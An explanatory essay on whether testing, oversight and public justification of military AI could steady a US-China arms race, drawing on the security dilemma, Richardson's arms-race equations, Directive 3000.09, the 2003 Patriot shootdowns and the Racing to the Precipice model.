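# Military AI safeguards and arms-race stability: testing, oversight and public justification

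## How safeguards on military AI might steady an arms race

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence analysis to target selection and autonomous weapons. The safeguards discussed here are testing, oversight by people outside the programme, and public justification. The usual argument for them is that they prevent accidents and unlawful killing. A more ambitious argument is that they could also calm the competition between rival states, above all the United States and China.

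In the most ambitious version of the argument, safeguards steady an arms race in several steps. They make military AI more transparent, because testing and oversight leave records and public justification puts some of those records on view. They make officials accountable, because officials must explain their decisions to someone who can impose consequences. They also give the technology legitimacy at home, meaning that the public and its institutions accept it as rightful. A foreign government that sees careful testing then has less reason to assume the worst, and citizens who know what their forces are doing can punish recklessness. As a result, each side responds less strongly to the other's build-up, and the race becomes less unstable.

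Safeguards on military AI can fail to steady an arms race if any one step fails, even when the others succeed. A state may test its weapons rigorously but publish nothing, or it may publish a great deal that its rival dismisses as propaganda. The rival may also believe what it reads and arm faster, because a reliable weapon is more dangerous to its targets than an unreliable one.

### The security dilemma

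In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) offer an early statement of part of this chain. They draw on a newer branch of the just war tradition, which asks how a state may prepare for war rather than when and how it may fight. From it they derive two duties for any state that develops weapons with AI in the targeting process. Before deploying such a weapon, the state must test its safety and reliability and review whether it can comply with international law. The state must also develop the weapon in a way that does not frighten other states into rushing out untested weapons of their own.

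International relations scholars call the fear behind that second duty the security dilemma, in which measures that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, whatever the first intended. The political scientist John Herz used the term in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave a much-cited definition in 1978. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives an example from the First World War. Fear of French work on poison gas helped push Germany towards chemical weapons, which increased suffering on both sides without giving either much military advantage.

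The security dilemma may not always be bad. Charles Glaser, another political scientist on whom Scharre draws, pointed out that a state may gain by making a rival less secure, for instance because the rival then hesitates to attack. The harm comes later, if the rival responds and both end up no safer, or worse off, than before. Glaser also argued that arming can be rational in some situations even when the rival is sure to follow. A government might therefore understand the dilemma and still choose not to ease it.

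Regan and Davidovic name two conditions that make the dilemma severe. One is a belief that attack has the advantage over defence, which makes waiting feel dangerous. The other is difficulty in telling offensive preparations from defensive ones, which leaves a peaceful state with no way to show that it is peaceful. They think AI worsens both. An outsider cannot see whether a weapon runs on AI, since the difference lies in software. Estimates of a rival's capability soon go out of date because the technology changes so fast. AI also has so many uses that a foreign government can hardly trace them all through another state's armed forces, and states have little shared experience of such weapons on which to base negotiations. Finally, a system that acts at machine speed seems to offer a decisive edge over a slower, remotely controlled opponent, which makes striking first look attractive.

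In their account, which differs a little from the usual one, fear comes first and leads a state to field weapons early and skip the checks. They say that good testing does not discharge a state's duty if its programme still sets off the dilemma. Testing has to be visible to reassure anyone, so they also propose measures aimed at foreign governments. A state should avoid boasting of an overwhelming advantage and should announce that it will deploy AI weapons only after ethical and legal review. It could also publish how its testing process works without giving away technical details. Later steps might include common definitions, codes of conduct and some form of inspection. These are all confidence-building measures, the mostly voluntary steps by which rivals try to reduce misunderstanding.

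The public commitment is the weakest point. Regan and Davidovic call it a "costly signal", citing the ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020. In standard usage, a costly signal reveals a state's intentions because a state with different intentions would find it too expensive to imitate. Publishing principles costs very little. Scharre uses the term more carefully. He treats such statements as worthwhile communication but reserves the term for spending on safety research and the means of testing. Such spending is harder to fake, though an aggressor also wants weapons that work and might well buy the same test ranges.

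Regan and Davidovic focus on what other states perceive and hardly discuss citizens, so an account of how accountability and legitimacy change a government's behaviour at home has to come from other sources. More recent writers have tended to assert the link between these domestic effects and international stability. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, expects much of military AI to stay secret but thinks that a satisfactory level of "translucency" in the most consequential uses would greatly enhance global stability. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, calls both responsible adoption and efforts to make international competition less risky essential to strategic stability.

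### Unstable races and unstable crises

"Stability" has at least two meanings in this debate, and a safeguard may improve one kind of stability without affecting the other. Arms-race instability means that each side's military build-up provokes a larger one from the other, with no level at which both stop. It develops over years through budgets and procurement plans. Crisis instability means that pressure or error during a confrontation makes one side likely to strike or escalate, which can happen within minutes.

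Slowing an arms race does not necessarily make a crisis less dangerous. Two states could hold their forces constant for decades and still face an unstable crisis if each believed that whoever fired first would disarm the other. They could also race to build forces that are easy to hide and useless for a surprise attack, which would waste a lot of money but give neither a reason to shoot first. Publishing a testing policy might slow a build-up, but it would do little for a commander who has four minutes to decide whether a warning is real, unless the testing had also improved the warning system.

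Writers often fold both conditions into the wider term "strategic stability". *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines it as a situation in which rivals deter one another and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. This definition mainly concerns crises. Trinkunas and Lin worry that new technologies could create incentives to strike first, raise the risk of accident and misperception, and distort leaders' judgement under stress. They also allow that AI could help by distinguishing real signals from noise during a crisis. A claim that responsible AI serves "strategic stability" is therefore unclear unless the author specifies which kind of stability is meant.

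Transparency needs a similar division. Transparency to rivals is what a foreign government can reliably learn about a state's military AI, and transparency to citizens is what the state's own legislature, auditors, press and public can learn. A classified briefing to a parliamentary committee increases transparency to citizens but, if nobody leaks, not to rivals. Successful espionage does the reverse. Marijan instead distinguishes "internal transparency", which is how well a military's own operators understand a system, from "external transparency", which is openness beyond that circle. Armed forces commit to the internal kind much more readily, so a government can promise "transparency" in good faith without telling its rivals or its citizens anything new.

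### A simple model of a race

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson devised a pair of equations in the first half of the twentieth century that show what it would take for a race to settle. Let x and y be the armament levels of two states, X and Y. Then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. The coefficient k measures how strongly X reacts to Y's arms, and l how strongly Y reacts to X's. The coefficients a and b represent domestic restraint, meaning the expense, fatigue and political opposition that grow with a state's own arsenal. The constants g and h represent standing grievances, which would push each state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

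Setting both speeds to zero gives the levels at which neither side would change anything:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

If grievances are positive, these levels are positive only if ab, the product of the two sides' restraint coefficients, exceeds kl, the product of their reaction coefficients. In that case the two arsenals move towards these levels from any starting point. If kl exceeds ab, both grow without limit. Grievances affect the levels at which the arsenals settle, but whether they settle depends only on whether ab exceeds kl.

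The argument about safeguards can be expressed using these terms. Better information about a rival's safeguards might reduce alarm, and so lower k and l. Demanding oversight might raise a and b, because each new programme would have to withstand scrutiny. Legitimacy might have the opposite effect on a and b, because a public that has come to regard military AI as safe and rightful may stop objecting to more of it. This mapping is only an illustration, and the numbers in the table are arbitrary. Both states have the same coefficients in each row, and both grievances equal 1.

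| Situation | a and b | k and l | ab | kl | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | Runs away |
| Better information calms reactions | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.49 | Settles, each side at 10 |
| Public support then weakens restraint | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.49 | Runs away |

In the last row, the race eventually grows at about 10 per cent per unit of time, the same rate as in the first row, because the loss of restraint at home cancels the gain from calmer reactions abroad.

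The table assumes that both states change together. If only Y adopts safeguards, X's reaction to Y (k) falls to 0.7, while Y's reaction to X (l) stays at 0.9. With restraint still at 0.8 on both sides, kl is 0.63, just below ab at 0.64. The race therefore settles, but at levels of 150 for X and 170 for Y, compared with 10 each under mutual safeguards. If Y's restraint then slips from 0.8 to 0.78, the race runs away again. In this example, safeguards on one side help, but they leave almost no margin for any complacency they might cause in the state that adopts them.

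Richardson's equations assume that states respond to the arms their rival actually has, but real governments respond to what they believe it has. If secrecy had led X to underestimate Y's arms, an honest disclosure by Y would make X arm faster. The model also treats armament as a single quantity, which suits battleships better than software, and it does not include crises.

### Whether "arms race" is the right name

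All of this assumes that an arms race exists. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has denied it for years. His 2021 article opens by stating that there is no AI arms race. He relies on a definition Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, under which an arms race is abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, caused by their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in a race exceeded 10 per cent and might reach 20 or 25. Scharre accepted that the United States and China were close enough rivals to qualify, but argued that AI spending was too low. Bloomberg Government had found about 5 billion dollars of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 per cent of the total.

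He repeated the point in an interview with Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said the competition was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense, since AI made up about 1 per cent of the defence budget, and he preferred the term "adoption competition". He estimated that the US military is five to ten years behind the commercial frontier in using AI, so a lead of six or twelve months for American laboratories over Chinese ones means nothing on the battlefield. In his view, the winner will be whichever force reorganises itself to use the AI that both can get.

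Many people still use the term, for opposite purposes. The researchers who signed a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons warned of a global AI arms race to prevent one. Will Roper, then head of acquisition for the US Air Force, wrote in 2020 of a "digital arms race with China" to urge his own side to move faster. Black discusses the dangers of an "escalating race" for advanced AI. Defense One even used the
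 phrase in the title of a December 2025 podcast episode with Scharre, *Paul Scharre explains the global AI arms race* (2025). Scharre, like Regan and Davidovic, advises governments not to speak of an arms race, because a state that believes it is in one has a motive to field weapons before they are ready. In Richardson's terms, the phrase could increase k and l.

The spending figures have also changed since Scharre first made his case. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, sought an increase of about 42 per cent in a single year. The request included 53.6 billion dollars for drones and defences against them, and 20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, puts the request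 for AI and the networks that link commanders to forces at 58.5 billion, including 46 billion for large-scale computing infrastructure over several years.

How much of this counts as "military AI" depends on the definition. The 58.5 billion is about 4 per cent of the 1.45 trillion requested, several times the share that Scharre cited. Adding the drones and other autonomous systems raises the share to around 9 per cent, but that is an upper limit because people still fly many of these machines by remote control. Only 6.8 billion, or about half of one per cent, was specifically for putting AI into platforms, systems and workflows. The most striking increase was in the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office, which rose from roughly 225 million dollars to about 55 billion, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones*.

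Congress, however, has not agreed to the full request. The drone money and the $46 billion for computing are both in a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate. As the budget deadline of 11 December 2026 approached, that route no longer seemed viable, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the package into its ordinary spending bill, but the bill provides just $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The committee described its total as the largest in American history after inflation. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it also described the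 total as 3.22 per cent of national output, well below the Cold War average.

If Congress granted the whole request, American spending would easily clear Wallace's threshold for growth, and Scharre's argument from small numbers would need revising. His argument already looks dated because the 1 per cent he quoted in 2025 came from work Bloomberg had done a couple of years earlier. Wallace also required a simultaneous surge on the other side, caused by the rivalry, and American budget papers cannot establish either condition. Fox News linked the drone money to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, where cheap drones have been exhausting expensive defences, which is a reason to buy drones whatever China does.

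The argument can hold even if the competition is not called an arms race. Scharre himself holds that states are caught in a security dilemma over AI, and he describes an "arms race in speed", using the term in the looser sense that biologists apply to predators and prey. Each side automates more because the other might react faster, and both end up with less control over events. On that view, the variable to track in Richardson's equations is how fast forces act, and a state could lose the race while its AI budget stayed modest.

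### Evidence for the whole chain

Regan and Davidovic, like Scharre, do not test whether safeguards at home calm rivalry with other states. All three base their recommendations on concepts and past weapons programmes. Marijan also presents the gain in stability as a judgement, and Black bases his conclusion on an analysis of how technology, organisation and doctrine interact.

Testing whether safeguards steady an arms race would require comparing states, or periods, with stronger and weaker safeguards and establishing what rival governments learned and believed about them. Researchers would then have to show that those beliefs changed what the rivals built, and separate that effect from other influences on defence budgets, such as a war or a change of president. This would be difficult because few states have serious military AI programmes, their experience is short, and records of the beliefs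 that matter most are classified. Each step is easier to study separately, because auditors publish reports, voters answer surveys and officers take part in war games.

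## Testing and review before a system is fielded

The argument starts with testing because overseers and citizens have little to examine until somebody has measured how a weapon behaves. Armed forces tested weapons long before machine learning, so most of the procedures already exist. AI makes those procedures harder to carry out, while governments are trying to shorten them.

### One system from requirement to use

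An army might want a program that examines surveillance drone video and marks possible mobile rocket launchers. An analyst would check each alert, and a commander would decide whether to strike. The program begins as a requirement, a written statement of what the army needs. The requirement should be something testers can measure, such as "finds 95 per cent of launchers in daylight", because no product can clearly fail a requirement to be "reliable". Commitments to responsible AI are harder to add to a finished product, and Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that they should be included at this stage, in terms that a contract can enforce.

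The developer then tests the program in the laboratory on labelled images that were not used in its training. Good scores on this test can mislead. Suppose the program recognises 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles. On a test set of 100 launchers and 100 lorries, it raises 97 alerts, and 95 of them are right. On a road network with 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, it raises 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so about two alerts in three are wrong. With the same error rates, the program produces a larger share of false alerts because launchers are much rarer on real roads than in the test set.

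In developmental tests, engineers install the program on a real drone and look for faults that smoke, vibration or a weak radio link might cause. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use it in conditions close to combat, preferably against people playing an enemy who tries to fool it. These tests measure the soldiers as well as the program. If two alerts in three are false, the analyst has many errors to catch, and a tired or hurried analyst may accept the machine's recommendations without adequate checking. Researchers call this tendency automation bias.

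Lawyers review new weapons separately from the testers. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's members to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain and China are members. The United States is not, but its own rules require similar reviews. The lawyers ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at military targets and spare civilians, which they can hardly answer for an AI system without error rates from the testers. They assess the weapon and its intended uses, while commanders and their legal advisers judge later strikes. Article 36 does not require states to publish the result of the review.

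A system must still be monitored after it is fielded, because the enemy's camouflage and the supplier's software will change. This step is easy to neglect. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of ten Pentagon officials surveyed by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, did not know whether their AI projects would be monitored after deployment.

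Testing also has to continue because updates can change how a system performs. A new version may detect launchers under trees, which the old version missed, but start mistaking buses for launchers. The old test results are then weak evidence about the new version, so testers have to repeat at least some of the tests.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Under its definitions, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen. The directive requires testing and legal review for both, and an additional review by senior officials only for some autonomous weapons. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons.

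The same recognition software could therefore face quite different rules depending on where the army puts it.

| Requirement under the directive | Alerts on an analyst's screen | Munition that strikes a target an operator chose | Munition that chooses and strikes its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in realistic conditions | Only if the software is part of a weapon system | Yes | Yes |
| Legal review | Only if the software is part of a weapon system | Yes | Yes |
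| Senior review | No | No | Yes, with exceptions |

An aid that the directive does not cover must still meet the Pentagon's ordinary rules for buying and testing equipment. The directive's written testing standard for weapons is demanding. Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended; if it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

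Senior officials review a weapon twice, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive also exempts several kinds of weapon, including those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision.

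A weapon that has passed senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those the officials approved. A supplier that retrains a model every month changes the algorithm each time, so how often the weapon is reviewed again depends heavily on who decides whether a change is substantial.

It is unclear how often the senior review has been used, if at all. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or officials had granted waivers. Later statements were vaguer. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports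 that the Pentagon repeatedly refused to discuss particular weapons, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still largely unforthcoming in the summer of 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped or altered a weapon, so foreign governments have little reason to find it reassuring.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. It also reversed several Biden administration oversight requirements. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late October.

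Commentators disagree about how far the update should go. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that can select targets and direct other weapons without an operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest revision. Under CSIS's wording, if commanders began to let the rocket-launcher program assign targets to armed drones by itself, the whole arrangement would need senior review, even though the program carries no explosives. CSIS wants this change partly to help the United States field such systems with confidence, and it also urges the military to start experimenting with autonomy now.

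### Why learned systems are hard to test

Conventional acceptance tests assume that testers can specify how a system should behave and then check that it does. Goussac and Boulanin contrast AI with aircraft and missiles, which give predictable outputs when the inputs and conditions are the same. A trained image classifier with fixed settings will usually give the same answer to the same picture too, but its answer to a slightly different picture is harder to predict. An engineer who knows that a wing holds under five tonnes and under seven can be confident that it will hold under six, because the physics of metal covers the loads in between. No comparable theory guarantees that a program which recognises a launcher in sunshine and in rain will also recognise it in fog.

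Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that conventional software meets its specification, but such proofs are difficult to apply to machine learning. For machine-learning systems, engineers rely mostly on simulations and field trials, which reveal only some of the ways a system might fail. When a system does fail, they may be unable to find the cause, because nobody can fully explain how the model got from its input to its output.

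Enemies can make the problem worse by building decoys that exploit a model's peculiarities or by tampering with its training data. Some systems also continue to learn after fielding, so the version in service may differ from any version testers examined.

Even a perfect test record proves less than it seems to. Suppose a system has an unknown failure rate p, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set that probability to 5 per cent:

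(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that a system's failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials without a failure. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

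A true failure rate of 1 per cent would produce about 100 failures in 10,000 uses, so whether that rate is good enough depends on how often the army uses the system.

The rule also assumes independent trials, which is easy to get wrong with video. Three hundred images from ten drone flights may amount to little more than ten trials if the light, terrain and vehicles stay the same throughout each flight. With ten trials and no failures, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate.

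Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that a system fails less than about 1 per cent of the time, but only in conditions like those in the tests. Successes in the Nevada desert provide little evidence about a Baltic winter, and more trials in Nevada would not help much. If the supplier updates the model every month, testers who start afresh each time need 3,600 clean trials a year to keep making the same claim. They can carry over some evidence from the previous version if they have good reason to think the change was small, but this is hard to judge when the model is opaque.

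Experts from rival countries have agreed on much of what good testing requires. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian, European and other specialists drew up over nearly two years of unofficial talks. They wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life and to use data from conditions close to those of deployment. They said test plans should identify possible catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command systems, and explain how testers will validate any simulations. They also wanted states to publish parts of their testing methods and to follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience with such systems.

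The participants were academics and former officials, so their agreement does not bind any government. But it does suggest that American and Chinese specialists share enough technical vocabulary to discuss testing, which would help if their governments ever wanted to compare procedures.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Rare failures can appear once a weapon is used in war, as happened with the Patriot air defence system. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. British investigators later concluded that the criteria for recognising such missiles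 were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, this time after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

In a January 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The board also explained why such unlikely errors had occurred. With some 60 Patriot units in the region and about 41,000 coalition flights, the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. By the rule of three, testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show that a failure happens less than once in a million encounters. No test range could have run that many, so some failures of this kind were bound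 to show up first in combat.

Testing had, however, revealed one important fault in advance. The board reported that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. More trials would not have helped, because nobody had the authority and the money to act on the results.

The Patriot ran on rules that engineers had written by hand, so investigators could examine the criteria that led to its errors. They would probably have had less to examine if it had used a learned model. The Patriot also resembles the systems that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review, because it is a supervised weapon that defends forces against missiles. The exemption makes sense in that people cannot always react fast enough without such defences and have decades of experience with them, though that experience includes these deaths.

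### Whether a better-tested weapon is less threatening

Testing could aid stability most directly by preventing accidents. The victims of the Patriot errors were allies, so the shootdowns led to an inquiry but no retaliation. A similar error against a Chinese aircraft near Taiwan could provoke retaliation, because the Chinese government already distrusts American intentions. Testing cannot rule out such an error, as the arithmetic shows, but it can reveal common faults and the conditions in which commanders should not use a system.

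Tested systems should also behave more predictably. A commander who knows a weapon's limits can keep it out of situations where it might start a fight by mistake. However, a rival that believes the weapon is very reliable may be less willing to accept that a strike was accidental, so a reputation for careful testing could make any remaining accidents more dangerous.

Testing might ease an arms race by slowing it down. If both sides spent two years testing each new weapon, each would have more time to learn what the other was building and less reason to rush. The benefit is doubtful if only one side waits, a problem studied in formal models of arms races. It is also unclear whether good testing delays weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) argues that the Pentagon could field weapons sooner if it involved testers earlier and tested in repeated small steps, because faults found late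 cause long delays. If GAO is right, better testing would produce safer weapons sooner, which might not reassure a rival.

Greater reliability also makes a weapon more threatening, sometimes much more so. Suppose a state wants to destroy 20 of its rival's radars at once and sends two autonomous drones against each. If each drone succeeds 60 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is about 3 per cent. If testing helps engineers raise each drone's success rate to 95 per cent, that chance rises to about 95 per cent. A surprise attack that would have been reckless is now plausible with the same number of drones. These figures are invented, and real failures would not be independent, but the rival has good reason to worry about that kind of improvement.

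During the Cold War, some arms controllers proposed limits on missile flight tests, in the hope that both superpowers would lose confidence in their ability to carry out a disarming first strike. On this view, poor testing can be stabilising, because leaders who doubt their weapons hesitate to start a war with them. But unreliable AI weapons pose a danger that an untested missile in its silo mostly does not. They may patrol for long periods close to the other side's forces, where a fault can cause an incident without anyone deciding to attack.

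Some tests check whether a weapon hits its target, and others check whether it stops when it should. Testing that a drone returns home when it loses contact, or stays inside a set area, reduces accidents and adds little to its power in a surprise attack. Testing that it can find camouflaged radars adds to that power but does little to reduce accidents. Directive 3000.09 requires both kinds of test, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much effort a rival puts into each.

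The effect of better testing also depends on the type of system. Better testing of a warning system is probably good for both sides, since neither gains from a false alarm. But for weapons suited to a surprise attack, the increase in threat could easily outweigh the reduction in accidents.

### Pressure to field faster

In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to become an "AI-first" force. He judged that moving too slowly was riskier than fielding AI with imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. The memo included testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles, and it set up a body that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also set a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

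Thirty days leaves little time for operational tests with real users, let alone thousands of independent trials. That may not matter much for a program that drafts emails, but for one that recommends targets, it would mean relying heavily on the developer's own results or on tests of an earlier version.

The memo cannot override the law of war or the federal law that bars major weapon programmes from full production before they complete operational testing. But Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute. Many AI tools are also far too small to count as major programmes, so the federal law, which is the strongest legal protection for testing, often does not cover them.

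The Pentagon has also reduced the office that checks operational tests. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that somebody outside the military services could judge whether their weapons worked. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. He said this would save more than $300 million a year and remove duplication. An independent check is meant to duplicate some work, however, and Directive 3000.09 gives this office a large share of the work on autonomous weapons. The office must oversee standards for realistic tests, judge whether certain weapons have met them, and help arrange monitoring after fielding.

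The same office is supposed to help rewrite the policies that GAO criticised in December 2025. GAO compared the Pentagon's testing rules with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers and users early and test repeatedly on digital twins, virtual copies of a product that engineers update with data from the real one. Some of these practices appeared in the Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases, but they were largely absent from the rules for major weapons and for a faster route known as the middle tier, which together account for most spending on weapons.

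GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the services agreed with seven and partly agreed with five, while the Navy rejected one, which concerned formal agreements with the people who would use its weapons. All 13 were still open in March 2026. Officials expected some of the revisions to take until the end of 2027 or January 2028, by which time a supplier that updates its model every month would have released more than 20 new versions.

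GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) suggests that pressure for speed has not made delivery much faster. The report covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes, mostly aircraft, ships, missiles and satellites rather than AI. The average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years. Programmes on the "middle tier" acquisition pathway are meant to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on immature technologies, and some finished without producing anything the military could field. The delays came largely from starting with technology that was not ready, a problem that cutting tests would not fix and might hide for longer.

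The push for speed has continued. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on weapons that defend against drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must grant interim approvals when tests show that the risk is low or manageable, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Sharing test results is sensible, and delays hurt troops under drone attack, but the memo also gives officials a reason not to voice doubts about a system.

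Goussac and Boulanin argue that states can move quickly and still act responsibly. They recognise the pressure for speed, since the war in Ukraine has shown that an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy adapts. They propose building checks into faster purchasing. If a military buys software in repeated small steps, each step can include a test and a named person responsible for the decision. They also want governments to keep enough expertise to test suppliers' claims themselves. This is harder when a military buys a finished product because, as an earlier SIPRI essay points out, it then has less control over how the developer designed and tested the product.

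They found it difficult to establish whether and how states with faster procedures were keeping their commitments to responsible AI. They therefore recommend that governments publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. Suppliers would benefit most directly, but foreign governments could read the documents too. An enemy might use exact error rates to work out how many decoys to build, so a government would probably publish its testing protocols and keep some of the numbers secret.

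### The British rules

Britain's rules apply to a wider range of AI. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It covers AI throughout the armed forces and the ministry, from autonomous machines to office software. Each large organisation within British defence must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their systems, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The rules apply throughout a system's life, including testing, use and later changes.

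The rocket-launcher program would fall under the British rules from the start, even if it only put alerts on a screen. Its status under the American directive would depend on whether it was part of a weapon. The British approach suits software better in this respect, since a model can move from an analyst's screen to an armed drone with little visible change. The American directive is more specific about weapons that choose their own targets, and it names the officials who must approve them.

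Both policies are internal, and in both countries the ministry that wants the system also decides whether it has passed. A foreign government can read how Britain intends to test its military AI, but JSP 936 does not require the ministry to publish how any particular system performed.

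## Why rivals may cut safety work when they race

Testing takes time, and a government may decide it cannot spare that time if it expects its rival to skip the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries are more likely to face this choice when they believe others are not taking comparable precautions. The best known of several formal models of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. They modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but thought the model could apply to any race with a large prize for coming first.

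### A race in which safety costs speed

In the two-player version, each state has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. Each state then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a state down, so its score in the race is c − s. The state with the higher score wins and deploys the technology, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster when it does.

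A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both states, whoever causes it. If e is 0, a state does not mind who wins, while if e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose both states know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. The laggard would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − D. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile when:

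s − D > (1 − e)s

This simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1, without tempting the laggard to overtake. If e = 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. With a lead of 0.8, the chance falls to 20 per cent. The average gap between two numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is one third, so the average risk is two thirds.

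If neither state knows any capability, including its own, both choose the same s and each expects to win half the time. If one state then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. With e = 1, winning is worth s more than losing, so the cut gains the state εs. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the half of cases the state would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal at s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. The general formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the same two figures.

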